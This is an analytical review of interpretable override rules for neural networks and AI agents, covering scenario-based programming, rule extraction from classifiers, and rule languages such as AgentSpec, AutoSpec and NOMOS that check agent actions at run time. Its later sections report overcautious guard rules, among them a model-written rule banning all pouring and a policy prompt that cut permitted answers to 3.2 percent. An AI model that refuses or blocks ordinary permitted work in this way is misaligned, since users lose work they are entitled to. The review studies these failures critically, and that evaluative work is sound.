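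In simulation, the scenarios did what Ashrov and Katz intended. The final rate matched the network's choice until the signal to yield, then fell to a fixed value, and later climbed back gradually. When the modified Aurora yielded to a conventional sender running beside it, that sender's throughput rose, and Ashrov and Katz speculate that the yielding caused the rise. The plotted run used the drop to a fixed rate, which blocking could also have expressed, so it provides little evidence about the halving rule that had caused the difficulty. Scavenger mode is also a new feature rather than a safety measure in the usual sense, so the experiment is better evidence that scenarios can extend a network's behaviour than that they can catch its dangerous outputs.

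### Rules that modify an output

To avoid proxies, Ashrov and Katz added modifier scenarios to the language. After the ordinary scenarios have declared their requests and blocks, the mechanism passes both sets to the modifier, whose function returns the event to trigger. The function may return an event that nobody requested, but by convention it may not return a blocked one, so a prohibition written as an ordinary block still holds.

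The override rule therefore generalizes from ⟨P, Q, α⟩ to ⟨P, Q, f⟩, where f is a function that turns the network's proposed output into a new one. The halving rule becomes f(x) = x/2. The old form is a special case in which f always returns the same output. A modifier can also test the scores in the current round, which a blocking scenario cannot. One example from Ashrov and Katz selects y₁ whenever x₁ is greater than x₂ and the score of y₂ exceeds 1.

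With this extension, Ashrov and Katz merged the two Aurora rules into a single scenario with three states: leave the rate alone, reduce it, or restore it. This removed the proxy events, so the other scenarios could again wait for the network's original output event. They describe the new version as more compact and direct, which is easy to believe with the proxies gone. But yielding and recovering are separate requirements, and a reader who wants to check one now has to find it inside a scenario that handles both.

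With several modifiers, precedence would matter again. Suppose one halves the rate and another raises any rate below 10 to 10. If the network chooses 12 and the halving comes first, the rate falls to 6 and then rises to 10. In the other order, the minimum leaves 12 unchanged and the halving then reduces it to 6. Ashrov and Katz assume a single modifier for simplicity, though they say that a collection of scenarios could implement it in practice. Someone would then have to specify the order, and readers would have to know it.

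In the older rule form, ⟨P, Q, α⟩, the replacement is always one named output, which anyone can read. The wider form, ⟨P, Q, f⟩, is more expressive but doesn't guarantee a readable replacement. The function f may be as simple as x/2, but the definition also allows a huge table or a second neural network, so the engineer has to keep f readable.

### The TurtleBot test

The robot has to reach a target without a map. Its network receives distance readings from a laser scanner and the direction and distance of the target. The network returns probabilities for moving forward, turning left and turning right. The system then draws an action at random according to these probabilities, and draws again if that action is blocked.

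Ashrov and Katz wrote two rules for it. The first blocks "forward" when the distance to an obstacle straight ahead is under 0.22, because moving forward would then cause a collision. Advocates of readable overrides have this sort of rule in mind, with one condition, one forbidden action, and an obvious purpose.

They designed their other rule after watching the robot fail. Weaker networks, such as those that succeeded about half the time, kept taking actions they had given a low probability, and these often ended in a collision. This "conservative" rule rejects any action whose probability is below a threshold. If the probabilities are 0.2 for forward, 0.5 for left and 0.3 for right, a threshold of 0.25 rules out moving forward, and a threshold of 0.4 leaves only the left turn.

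At a threshold of 0.6, no action would qualify. The original version used a proxy that evaluated the network and drew actions until it got an acceptable one, so here it would never finish. The modifier version chooses directly among the actions above the threshold and can lower the threshold when there are none.

For the test, Ashrov and Katz trained a collection of networks with success rates from 4 to 96 percent. Each one attempted a maze from 100 random starting points without the conservative rule and then again with it. They report the results mainly as charts:

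| Measure | Change with the conservative rule |
|---|---|
| Collisions | Significant reduction, smaller for networks that were already good |
| Mazes solved | General improvement, which they discuss mainly for networks with success rates of 16 to 70 percent |
| Steps per successful run | Lower on average |

The results suggest that the rule did not often reject good actions. Frequent false overrides should have made the robot slower or less successful, but it became faster and more successful. The average number of steps covers only successful runs, so the averages with and without the rule may describe different sets of starting points. However, if the rule had mainly added successes from difficult starting points, the average would probably have risen instead of falling.

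It is less clear that the rule itself caused the improvement. The threshold mostly removes randomness, and always taking the most probable action would do that more simply. Ashrov and Katz do not report a comparison with this simpler method. If it produced the same improvement, the experiment would be stronger evidence against choosing actions randomly than for override rules.

The experiment also measured the conservative rule, which is the less transparent of the two. That rule acts when the network assigns a low probability, and the situations in which this happens are as obscure as the network itself, whereas a reader of the obstacle rule knows in which physical situations it will act. Ashrov and Katz give no separate collision figures for the obstacle rule. They also trained and tested the robot in a single fixed maze, so the results may not carry over to other surroundings.

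### Scenarios as penalties in training

Scenarios can also influence a network before deployment. *Scenario-Assisted Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yerushalmi, Amir and colleagues, 2022) ran a scenario alongside Aurora's training. The scenario blocked a third consecutive increase in the sending rate, to keep Aurora from crowding out other senders. The network could still choose the blocked action, but it received a penalty instead of its normal reward.

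Violations fell from between 9 and 11 percent of steps to about 0.34 percent, and the network's overall reward was similar. Training took about 40,000 rounds instead of 3,000. Penalties below 2 had too little effect, and penalties of 10 or more disrupted the learning of the main task. Using the same scenario as an override rule would have cut violations to zero without retraining, but training has the advantage that the network can learn to work within the restriction.

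*Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Robotics via Scenario-Based Programming* (Corsi, Yerushalmi and colleagues, 2022) replaced the fixed penalty with weights that adjust during training. Its three scenarios forbade TurtleBot to reverse a turn it had just made, to turn more than 180 degrees in one direction, or to turn away when the path to the target was clear. The success rate rose from about 87 to about 95 percent, and the unwanted behaviours almost disappeared.

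Even rare violations matter if the rule concerns safety. Corsi and colleagues used a verifier to check 60 networks trained in this way. It proved that 38 would never reverse a turn and found violations in the other 22. For the rule about turning when the path was clear, it proved 34 networks correct, found violations in 9 and ran out of time on 17. All 60 networks trained without the scenarios violated both rules. Unlike a block, a penalty makes a bad output less likely without ruling it out.

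One advantage of penalties is that they cannot cause a deadlock. If an engineer turned Corsi and colleagues' scenarios into override rules and added the obstacle rule, the robot could get stuck. After the robot turned left 180 degrees, the rules would forbid it from turning further left or back to the right. If an obstacle were closer than 0.22, they would also forbid moving forward, its only remaining action.

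### Language models as authors of scenarios

Few engineers know how to write scenarios. In *On Integrating Large Language Models and Scenario-Based Programming for Improving Software Reliability*, Berzack and Katz (2025) had a language model write them for a program that plays the board game Connect4. The scenarios made up the whole program, so there was no neural controller to override. The model wrote one scenario at a time, and the engineers inspected each before adding it. They ran a verifier to find games that the program could lose, showed these to the model and asked for a fix. In one case, the opponent had three discs in a diagonal line with both ends open. The model could not identify the problem, but it wrote a scenario to prevent it after the engineers explained it.

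The player won every game against three existing programs. It played two of them only once each, because they always play the same way, and played the third ten times. Berzack and Katz could prove a forced win only from six fixed openings, because Connect4 has too many positions for the verifier to cover the full game. They acknowledge that the player can still lose in cases that no scenario handles.

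Absolute blocking proved too rigid for this task. A scenario might block a move that would win the game immediately because it would let the opponent set up a double threat later, and no other scenario could lift the block. At the language model's suggestion, Berzack and Katz gave each request and each block a numerical priority, so that a request with a high enough priority overrides a "soft" block. A block with infinite priority is still absolute.

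Soft blocks make the rules more expressive but harder to read. Someone who reads an ordinary block in one scenario knows that the forbidden event cannot happen while the block lasts, but with a soft block, they also have to check whether any scenario might request the event with a higher priority. In the Connect4 program, winning has priority 20,000 and stopping a threat has 19,900, and a reader can interpret these numbers only by comparing them with the other priorities. For override rules that prevent real danger, it would be safer to keep the blocks absolute and use priorities only for preferences.

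More recently, Ashrov, Yaacov and Katz (2026) tested whether a language model can extend a scenario program that people have already written. In *From Domain Knowledge to Composable Reactive Code*, they built the card game Taki from scenarios and asked GPT-5.4 to add a playing strategy. The game's existing scenarios block illegal moves, much as DeepRM's scenario blocks empty slots, so the new scenarios only had to express preferences among legal moves.

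The resulting player won 64.9 percent of 10,000 games against a random player, while strategies that the same model wrote in ordinary Python won between 59.4 and 62.5 percent. The difference was smaller in direct matches, where the scenarios won 51.2 to 52.3 percent of games. No deadlock occurred, even when the researchers added a blocking rule and ran another 40,000 games. Because they generated only one program of each kind, another attempt might rank them differently. Ashrov and colleagues also say they did not study how well engineers understand or review the generated scenarios. This omission matters more when a model writes the rules, because the engineer then has to read code that nobody on the team wrote.

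### Chosen rules and unforeseen failures

In all four case studies, the researchers chose which rules to write. DeepRM's empty slots were a known fault for which Python code already existed. Ashrov and Katz wanted to add scavenger mode as a feature, and they designed the conservative rule after watching TurtleBot make mistakes. This is a reasonable way to develop a method, but it cannot measure coverage, because nobody first listed the network's dangerous outputs and then counted how many the rules caught.

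The case studies also did not test any readers. The claim that scenarios are easier to understand than Python checks rests on how the examples look and on the general argument that scenarios match the way people describe requirements. *Structured behavioral programming idioms*, by Ashrov, Gordon and colleagues, who work with scenarios themselves, describes a weakness caused by the language's wordy and complex constructs. A later paper by Ashrov, Sturm and colleagues, *A Study on the Comprehensibility of Behavioral Programming Variants*, tested 109 engineering students on scenario code that included override rules, but it compared two kinds of scenario with each other, not with Python. Ashrov and Katz accept that other programming methods could work just as well for override rules, and they consider built-in blocking the main advantage of scenarios.

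A deeper objection is that people can write rules only for failures they can foresee and describe. Carmel and Katz (2023), in *On Reducing Undesirable Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, argue that this is often the hard part, because engineers may recognise a bad decision without being able to state the general condition behind it. Carmel and Katz therefore ask an expert only to label individual decisions as good or bad. A program then learns to separate the two with a decision tree, which is a branching series of yes-or-no questions. The expert can read and correct the tree before the engineers use it to penalise bad decisions in training. Carmel and Katz found trees easier to inspect when they were only about five questions deep.

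Carmel and Katz's method reduced bad decisions in all three systems they tried, but slightly reduced performance in one. It only partly answers the objection, because the expert still has to recognise the failure. For Aurora, the failure was lowering the sending rate on a nearly perfect connection. To find examples, they searched for cases with very low delays and ten consecutive readings in which the ratio of packets sent to packets received was below 1.2. An engineer who can state that search condition already has most of an override rule.

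The usual reply is that rules do not have to be complete from the start. When a new failure appears, an engineer can add a scenario for it without retraining the network and, ideally, without changing the other scenarios. In one successful example, Berzack and Katz turned losing games into test scenarios, which they could rerun later to check that the same loss was no longer possible.

Adding a rule after a failure works best where the first failure does little harm. A scheduler that assigns resources to a missing job wastes some capacity until someone fixes it the next day, but a rule written after a robot injures a person comes too late to prevent that injury. Simulation and verification can reveal some failures before deployment, but only if someone has specified what counts as a failure. Each new rule also makes the set longer to read and can conflict with earlier rules, so the engineer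 has to check for deadlocks again.

Katz argues that accumulating rules will not make the network obsolete, and DeepRM illustrates why. Its scenario excludes the empty slots but does not help choose among the real jobs, which is where the network outperformed the hand-designed methods. To replace the network, engineers would have to write rules that choose well in every situation, which is much harder than forbidding a few plainly wrong choices. The Connect4 player is built entirely from rules for choosing moves, and it can still lose after many rounds of correction, even though the game is simple.

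## How large a rule set must be to match a classifier

Nobody has written rules that completely replace DeepRM's network, so how many rules that would take is unknown. Researchers have measured the number needed for classifiers of tabular data, where each case is a row of named values, such as a loan applicant's age and income. They plot the number of rules against either accuracy (the share of cases the rules classify correctly) or agreement (the share of cases where the rules and the network give the same answer).

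### Turning a whole network into a rule list

In *NN2Rules*, Lal and Mithal (2022) convert a trained network into a list of rules that gives the same answer as the network on every possible input. The inputs have to be categories, so they sort numbers such as age into three bins.

Their example is a small network that classifies a tomato as ripe or not from its colour (red or yellow) and size (small, medium or big). The algorithm starts with the first layer and lists the combinations of values that activate each neuron, along with the weighted sum for each combination. It combines these lists layer by layer until it reaches the output, where it keeps the combinations that lead to "ripe". The result for the tomato network is two rules, "red and medium" and "red and big". A person would write "red and not small", but a condition in this rule language can only specify one value of one feature.

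Lal and Mithal then tested the method on four public datasets, using networks with only nine hidden neurons. They also made a shorter version of each list by keeping only the rules that matched at least one training record.

| Dataset | Rules in full list | Rules in short list | Network's accuracy | Agreement of short list, all test cases | Agreement of short list, network's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
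| Adult (income above $50,000) | 12,802 | 553 | 85.4% | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Contraception | 2,064 | 134 | 64.7% | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery admissions | 280 | 242 | 98.8% | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Car acceptability | 182 | 163 | 96.2% | 94.5% | 53.8% |

The full list for Adult is far too long to read, and it covers only the positive answers of a tiny network. It is about seven times as long as a plain list of the 1,793 different positive cases in the training data. Some of this length comes from the algorithm, which requires every rule to include the features in a fixed order. A condition on the third feature alone therefore becomes nine rules if the two features before it have three values each. Lal and Mithal acknowledge this fragmentation, and a better algorithm might find a much shorter list.

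On Adult, about 96 percent of the rules describe combinations that appear in no training record. Dropping them lowers agreement by less than one percentage point, because such combinations rarely appear in the test data either. But unfamiliar inputs are a main concern for someone writing override rules, and the shortened list no longer describes what the network does with them.

The last column of the table shows how often the short list reproduces the network's mistakes, which matters for safety. On Nursery, removing 38 of 280 rules barely affects overall agreement, but the list then reproduces only about half of the mistakes. Judging by the percentages, the network made only about 32 errors on Nursery and 13 on Cars, so the figures for these two datasets are rough. They still show that a rule list can agree with a network on almost all inputs and be a poor guide to where the network fails.

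### Short rule sets that are just as accurate

Much shorter rule sets can match a network's accuracy. In *NeuroRule*, Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) evolve rule sets by repeatedly mutating and recombining them, favouring those that best reproduce a network's answers. One version of the search also favours rule sets with fewer conditions. Using three medical datasets, they trained each network only on patients whose measurements all lay in the middle of the range, then tested it on other patients from the middle and on patients with extreme values.

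Without the pressure to be brief, the rule sets averaged between 39 and 197 conditions. With it, they averaged between 1.5 and 13.9. These are the results when the middle group contained 80 percent of the data:

| Dataset | Average conditions | Middle patients: network / rules | Extreme patients: network / rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 1.5 | 100.0% / 94.7% | 75.9% / 92.5% |
| Heart disease | 7.0 | 88.8% / 89.3% | 77.7% / 84.8% |
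| Diabetes | 5.8 | 74.9% / 72.4% | 69.2% / 69.8% |

Kodavanti and colleagues write that their results "challenge this trade-off" between performance and explainability, based on a comparison of short and long rule sets. Across 18 comparisons, covering three datasets, three ways of splitting the data and two groups of patients, the short sets were more accurate in eight, less accurate in nine and equally accurate in one. No difference exceeded 2.3 percentage points, so the extra conditions in the long sets added almost no accuracy.

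The short rules did worse than the network on middle patients in eight of nine cases and better on extreme patients in seven of nine. The trade-off therefore remains on the kind of data the network was trained for, though it is usually small. It disappears mainly on unfamiliar data, where the network does badly.

The datasets also make it easier for short rules to match the network. In the breast cancer data, one or two measurements are almost enough to separate the two diagnoses. In the diabetes data, the network itself is right only about three times in four, so the rules don't need high accuracy to match it.

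These scores measure agreement with the patients' real diagnoses. Kodavanti and colleagues do not report how often the final rules agree with the network, and the two measures can differ widely. If a network and a rule set are each wrong on 30 percent of cases, they may disagree on as many as 60 percent. Rules they evolved directly from the patient records, without a network, were about as accurate, which suggests that the short rules mostly describe the disease rather than the network.

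In another experiment, Kodavanti and colleagues evolved rules from random inputs and the network's answers to them, instead of from real patients. On heart disease, the rules' accuracy on middle patients fell from 90.0 to 83.5 percent. They suggest that the network's boundaries are poor where it had little training data, and that the new rules reproduced them. Rules evolved from real patients would miss this part of the network's behaviour.

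The HELOC loan data come from homeowners who applied for credit, and the task is to predict whether they will repay. A few rules can do this almost as accurately as a neural network. In *Learning Accurate and Interpretable Decision Rule Sets from Neural Networks*, Qiao, Wang and Lin (2021) trained a network whose neurons each translate directly into a rule. It reached 69.7 percent accuracy with about two rules of six conditions each, compared with 70.6 percent for an ordinary six-layer network. Another method in their comparison reached 68.7 percent with little more than a single rule of two conditions.

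In *Re-interpreting rules interpretability*, Adilova, Kamp and colleagues (2023) instead imitated a classifier trained on HELOC, and needed 384 rules with 3,019 conditions. Their classifier was a random forest, a group of decision trees that vote, and they let its trees grow until it fitted the data perfectly. They also left out some records and features, so the two studies are not exactly comparable, but this can't explain a difference as large as two rules versus 384. Most of the 384 rules must describe peculiarities of the forest that barely help predict who will repay.

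Short rules do not always match a neural network's accuracy. On data from a gamma-ray telescope, Qiao and colleagues needed about 18 rules to reach 84.4 percent accuracy, while an ordinary network reached 87.1 percent.

### Rules for some cases and a network for the rest

Rules do not have to handle every case. Wang and Lin (2019), in *Hybrid Predictive Model*, put a short rule set in front of an existing classifier. If a case meets one of the rules, the rule decides it, and otherwise the classifier does. Their search minimises

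error + α₁ × (number of conditions) − α₂ × (share of cases decided by rules)

where the engineer chooses α₁ and α₂ to set how much brevity and the rules' share are worth. Researchers call this share "transparency". It differs from coverage, because it counts all the cases that the rules decide, whether or not the classifier would have got them wrong.

Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, give the engineer more direct control. The engineer sets a minimum share, and an exact search finds the best rule list that reaches it, using up to 300 candidate rules. These are some of the resulting systems:

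| Task | Source | Rules | Share decided by rules | Accuracy | Classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | Wang and Lin | 2 | 71.6% | 85.0% | 85.6% |
| Juvenile delinquency | Wang and Lin | 2 | 80.0% | 90.6% | 90.4% |
| Employment | Ferry and colleagues | 4 | 73.0% | 73.7% | about the same |
| Reoffending within two years | Ferry and colleagues | 3 | 42.7% | 68.1% | lower |

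On the income data, accuracy stays almost flat until the rules decide about half of the cases. On the delinquency data, it rises slightly until the rules decide 80 percent of the cases, then drops quickly. But on two other datasets, on coupon offers and police searches, Wang and Lin found that accuracy fell steadily as the rules decided more cases. The gap between the best classifier and the best fully readable model was largest on the coupon data, where their accuracies were 77.4 and 67.8 percent.

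On the reoffending data, the rules improved on the classifier. One of them predicts that a person aged 30 or over with no earlier crimes will not reoffend. Ferry and colleagues attribute the improvement to simple rules being less likely to fit accidental patterns in the training data.

The classifiers in the table are combinations of decision trees. Wang and Lin used neural networks only on text, where accuracy again fell slowly at first and then faster. The methods need only the classifier's answers, so they should also work with a neural network on tabular data. One of the odd rules from the text experiments labels a review of a doctor as useful if it contains "age" and does not contain "worth". An engineer can easily predict what this rule will do but has no way to judge whether it should label reviews this way.

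These systems solve almost the opposite problem from override rules. Their rules handle the easy cases, which don't need a complex classifier, and leave the hard ones to the classifier. Ferry and colleagues point out that this still helps with certification, because experts can check the rules once and concentrate on the remaining cases. The rules do not make the classifier's answers on those cases any safer.

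Methods of this kind are also unlikely to find a rule for a rare danger. Wang and Lin prove that the best rule set under their formula contains no rule for the positive class that covers α₁N or fewer of the N training records. On the income data, even their smallest α₁, 0.001, excludes any such rule that covers fewer than about 40 people. Ferry and colleagues consider only candidate rules that apply to at least 1 percent of the records. A failure that affects one case in ten thousand would never get its own rule under either method, however serious it was. People who write override rules by hand can give such a failure as much weight as they like.

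In *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) measured the largest difference between demographic groups in the share of people whose cases the rules decide. If the rules decide 80 percent of cases in one group and 50 percent in another, the disparity is 0.3. They found substantial disparities on three standard datasets when the rules and the classifier both handled many cases. For some methods, imposing a limit on the disparity greatly reduced it with little loss of accuracy.

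They also found that almost equally accurate systems can send the same person to different parts of the system, so whether someone gets a readable decision may depend on an arbitrary choice between models. This weakens the idea that the data contain one natural region for rules to take over.

### Editing a rule on top of a fixed model

*User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations* (Daly, Mattetti and colleagues, 2022) describes a way for people to correct a model that is already in use. In its example, a bank's policy was to approve applicants over 30 with an income above $50,000 and a master's degree. The bank lowers the age limit to 26, but the model learned from old decisions and may still reject people between 26 and 30.

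The system presents a rule that approximately explains the model's decision, and the user changes "age > 30" to "age > 26". When the model rejects a 28-year-old applicant with the right income and degree, the system reruns the model with her age set just above 30. If the model now approves her, her age was the obstacle, and the system approves her. If the model still rejects her, something other than her age caused the rejection, and the rejection stands.

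An ordinary override rule would approve everyone who meets the three conditions, including people whom the model had rejected for a good reason, such as unpaid debts. The second query avoids these false overrides without adding any conditions, but it makes the rule less predictable. Someone who reads the rule can tell which applicants get a second query but not which ones will be approved, because that still depends on the model's output.

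Daly and colleagues argue that people can often correct a few important conditions even if they could not write down the whole decision. A rule set that replaced the model would have to include every other factor the model uses, and would grow harder to read as it became more accurate, whereas a correction only has to cover what has changed. But they assume that users' corrections never conflict, and leave finding conflicts to other methods.

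### Imitation and prohibition

Rules that imitate a network have to reproduce its answers everywhere, so imitating a more complicated network generally takes more rules. To prohibit an output, however, rules only have to cover the situations where it is dangerous. For example, TurtleBot's obstacle rule needs one condition, whatever network steers the robot.

Prohibiting an output often takes few rules, because the rules do not have to match the network's mistakes exactly. Suppose a bank must never lend to anyone under 18, and its network approves a few minors with unusual combinations of income and employment. Describing exactly which minors it approves might take hundreds of rules, but the single rule "if the applicant is under 18, refuse" covers them all. That rule also fires on minors whom the network would have refused anyway, which leaves those decisions unchanged.

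In general, the rules must fire in every dangerous case and must not fire where the replacement would do harm. In all other cases, it doesn't matter whether they fire. A single rule is enough if some simple condition holds in every dangerous case and the replacement is acceptable wherever that condition holds. Lending to minors meets this requirement, as do DeepRM's empty slots, where scheduling a job is never right.

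Loan applicants who will fail to repay are scattered among similar applicants who will repay, and no short condition separates the two groups. The boundary between them can be irregular. Adilova and colleagues found groups of HELOC rules that differed in just one condition but had opposite outcomes. An applicant rejected by one rule could satisfy a rule for approval after a small change in a single value, such as the percentage of instalment loans.

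This irregularity makes it hard to shorten a rule set without changing its answers. Their method merges two rules with the same outcome into one broader rule, which may also cover some rules with the opposite outcome, up to a set threshold. As they loosened the threshold on HELOC, agreement with the original 384 rules fell to 95 percent at 313 rules, 85 percent at 257 and 73 percent at 158, which is still too many rules to read comfortably.

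Adilova and colleagues sorted records of unborn babies' heartbeats into healthy, suspect and pathological with a decision tree of 109 rules. When they cut these to 54, agreement was 90 percent. One rule with a single condition correctly described 881 healthy records out of the 1,700 used for training. Another rule described only one record and could not be merged with any other rule. If the rare records are the dangerous ones, a few broad rules will describe most of the data and still miss them.

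When the dangerous region is irregular, an engineer can add narrow rules until the set is nearly as long as one that fully imitates the classifier, or write a broad rule and accept false overrides. If one case in five within a region is dangerous, a single rule for the whole region causes four false overrides for every danger it stops. Whether this is acceptable depends on what replaces the classifier's decision. A bank could reasonably send all five applications to a loan officer, but refusing all five would be unfair to four applicants and lose the bank business.

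## Rule languages tested on AI agents

A bank's rule can override a classifier by sending doubtful applications to a loan officer. Developers now attach similar rules to AI agents, in which a language model carries out a task by choosing actions such as running a program, cancelling a booking or moving a robot's arm. The rule checks each proposed action before the agent carries it out, and either accepts or replaces it. Unlike a classifier, an agent can often try something else after a refusal, so a false override may add a few steps instead of making the whole task fail. Several research teams have counted both the dangerous actions that their rules caught and the harmless ones that they stopped.

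An early comparison, *GuardAgent* (Xiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), tested what it called "hardcoded safety rules" by adding a hospital's access policy to the instructions of an agent that answers questions about patient records. With GPT-4, the agent correctly judged whether to refuse in 81 percent of cases, but it answered only 3.2 percent of the permitted questions correctly, compared with 100 percent without the policy. Nothing outside the model enforced the policy, so this is a result about prompting rather than override rules.

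The rule languages that followed check conditions with ordinary program code, unlike rules that test a model's internal signals or use everyday language.

### Trigger, check and enforcement

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, introduced a small language in which each rule names a trigger, some checks and an enforcement. This rule stops a household robot from pouring liquid onto things that it would damage:

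```
rule @stop_pouring_damage
trigger pour
check !is_into_wettable_object
enforce stop
end
```

The trigger is the event that activates the rule, here a proposal to pour. The check is a predicate defined by a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants, and the exclamation mark means "not". If someone tells the robot to pour a mug of water over a laptop, it can still fill the mug and find the laptop, but the rule ends the task before it pours. Instead of stopping the agent, an enforcement can ask the user, carry out a substitute action or make the language model reconsider.

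The trigger and checks in an AgentSpec rule correspond to P and Q in Katz's triple ⟨P, Q, α⟩, and the enforcement corresponds to α. An AgentSpec check can examine the situation and the proposed action together, which the triple does not allow, so DeepRM's fix for empty job slots would take one rule instead of ten.

AgentSpec joins the checks in a rule only with "and". A condition such as "at least 3 of 10 warning signs are on" would therefore take 120 rules, unless a programmer writes a Python function that counts the signs and uses it as a predicate. The rule then fits on one line, but its reader does not see the counting code.

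### What the AgentSpec rules caught

Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on three kinds of agent, then had OpenAI's o1 model write rules for the same agents:

| Agent | Hand-written rules | Rules written by o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs computer programs | Flagged over 90% of risky programs | Flagged 87% of risky cases |
| Controls a household robot | Stopped every hazardous task | Caught 71% of unsafe cases |
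| Drives a simulated car | Prevented law-breaking in 8 of 8 scenarios | Prevented it in 5 of 8 |

The programming agent received 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories, and tried to run a program for 422 of them. In two categories, the programs did not contain the intended flaw. The rules flagged 333 of the 364 programs in the other categories. Most of the programs they missed were in one category, programs that leak information through a side channel such as timing, where the rules flagged only 3 of 25.

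The researchers inspected the 333 flagged programs and let 58 run because those programs were harmless. A flag led only to an inspection, so each mistake took a little of someone's time. If the enforcement had been "stop", the same 58 flags would have been false overrides. The test also contained no ordinary programming requests, so it did not measure how often the rules would interrupt normal work.

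Wang and colleagues did test the robot on safe tasks. It completed 58.6 percent of them without the rules and 54.3 percent with them, a net loss of about one in 13 of the tasks it would otherwise have finished. The rules prevented hazards that had occurred in up to 79 percent of tasks, depending on the category. The pouring rule alone covered 96 of the 250 risky scenarios.

A later test was much less favourable. *AUTOSPEC* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applied expert-written AgentSpec rules to recorded runs that people had labelled safe or unsafe. On programming tasks, the rules caught 37 of 38 unsafe runs but raised 31 false alarms. On household tasks, they raised no false alarms but missed 35 of 52 unsafe runs. These runs came from the same benchmark on which Wang and colleagues had reported no remaining hazards.

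The two teams counted different things as dangerous. Ma and colleagues labelled a run unsafe if, for example, the robot approached a stove without precautions or carried liquid near electronics. Wang and colleagues wrote their rules from descriptions of the risks in their own test, so their perfect score on the household tasks means that the rules covered a known list of hazards. The later result suggests how much the score can change with a different list.

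### When a language model writes the rules

Rules written by o1 failed in ways that a careful engineer might have avoided. In two of the three driving failures, the rule did not specify the correct behaviour at traffic lights. In the third, the rule limited the car's speed in fog or rain only when it was in the fast lane. In rules meant to stop programs from deleting critical files, o1 tended to protect the files named in its examples and overlook similar ones.

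Vague requirements could lead to rules that were too rigid. Given a guideline against pouring liquids with unsafe results, o1 banned all pouring, so the robot could not water a plant. To prevent collisions, o1 made the car stop suddenly whenever an obstacle came within five metres, whereas the hand-written rule adjusted the distances for following, yielding and overtaking. Wang and colleagues suggest stating requirements more precisely, which would help but would leave the engineer with much of the work again.

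In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a language model turn the written policies of an airline and a shop into rules for customer-service agents. The model could use only 34 predicates, which programmers had defined in advance. Without further checking, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules it produced could not work. One retail rule blocked every tool, including the two lookup tools that identify customers, until the agent had identified the customer.

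A closed vocabulary makes such faults easy to find. For each predicate, a table lists the tools that can make it true and the information it reads, so a program can detect the blocked lookup tools by comparing names. Yu and colleagues repair or discard faulty rules this way, without a theorem prover or another language model. But their program checks rules one at a time, so it accepts two rules that each block the tool the other needs. Two of Katz's scenarios can deadlock in the same way.

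With 10 checked rules for the airline and 5 for the shop, violations fell from 66.3 to 2.6 percent of the agent's changes to bookings, and from 30.8 to 6.9 percent of its changes to orders. The airline agent made only a third as many changes, but its success rate rose from 39 to 48 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Its probability of completing a task in all three attempts rose more clearly, from 23 to 37 percent.

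The remaining errors show how a clear rule can differ from the policy behind it. Of the 40 remaining retail violations, 21 involved two clauses that no rule covered. The airline policy bars holders of basic-economy tickets from changing their flights but lets them upgrade their cabin. The agent uses the same tool for both, and one rule blocked the tool, so it stopped the upgrades too. Yu and colleagues measured violations with a separate set of 16 hand-written rules that contained the same mistake, so these false overrides counted as correct.

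### Learning exceptions from labelled runs

AutoSpec, the system that Ma and colleagues built, starts from existing expert rules and corrects them with labelled examples. If a rule flags a safe run, AutoSpec looks for an exception to add. If the rules miss an unsafe run, it can add another condition under which they fire. Ma and colleagues illustrate this with a rule about deleting files, which grows in two steps:

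1. Flag any destructive file operation.
2. Flag any destructive file operation unless it affects a temporary file.
3. Flag the cases in step 2, and also any use of a particular Python command that deletes whole folders.

AutoSpec chooses each change using inductive logic programming, a method that learns logical rules from examples. A solver looks for the smallest combination of predicates that is true of the missed unsafe runs and of none of the wrongly flagged safe ones. AutoSpec turns the result into several possible edits, tries each on the labelled runs, and keeps the best. It can use only the 16 to 24 predicates available for each type of agent, so if no combination can explain an example, a programmer probably needs to add a predicate.

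Ma and colleagues rate the rules by their F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged runs that were unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe runs that the rules flagged):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On programming tasks, the rules had an F1 of 0.973 on the runs used to learn them and 0.957 on new runs. They raised no false alarms on the new runs and caught 92 percent of the unsafe ones. On household tasks, F1 was 0.889 on the runs used for learning and 0.842 on new runs, where one in five alarms was false.

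These results come from only 291 runs, and the programming runs averaged fewer than two steps. Ma and colleagues also had a language model generate the safe programming runs and told it to avoid triggering the security predicates. AutoSpec builds its rules from such predicates, so false alarms were probably rarer than they would be in ordinary use.

In a small user study, 10 practitioners compared AutoSpec's rules with the decisions and explanations of a language model acting as a classifier. Each saw four scenarios and rated both methods from 1 to 5 on interpretability, ease of modification, and trust. Of the 120 resulting pairs of ratings, 101 favoured the rules and 19 were ties. The rules averaged 4.97 for interpretability and the classifier averaged 3.45. The gap was wider for ease of modification, where the rules averaged 4.83 and the classifier 2.73.

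The study measured preference and perceived clarity. It showed participants the correct label along with each explanation and did not ask them to predict what a rule would do in a new case, which would have tested whether they understood it correctly. The 120 comparisons are not independent, because each person contributed 12. Still, the participants suggested exact edits to the rules and doubted that changing a classifier's instructions would have only the intended effect. This supports the modest claim that practitioners would rather maintain rules than a classifier's prompt.

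AutoSpec does little to keep its rules short. It chooses the edit with the highest F1 and uses the number of rules only as a final tie-breaker. A rule with many exceptions may be hard to read, even if each exception is easy to read by itself.

### A fixed menu of templates

MetaAct restricts the language much further. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *METAACT*, let a language model learn from failed and successful runs, but it can write a rule only by filling in one of six templates:

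- Do one type of action before another.
- Do not repeat an action that has just changed nothing.
- Do not choose an option whose effect has already occurred.
- Do not return to a place already visited since a certain action.
- Replace a vague reference, such as "the substance", with the object that the goal implies.
- Limit a type of action to objects that the goal mentions.

The model fills the blanks with a fixed set of functions that extract information from the goal's wording. In ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments, an agent can mistakenly end a task immediately by focusing on the test object before the thermometer. The first template prevents the agent from focusing on the test object until it has focused on the thermometer.

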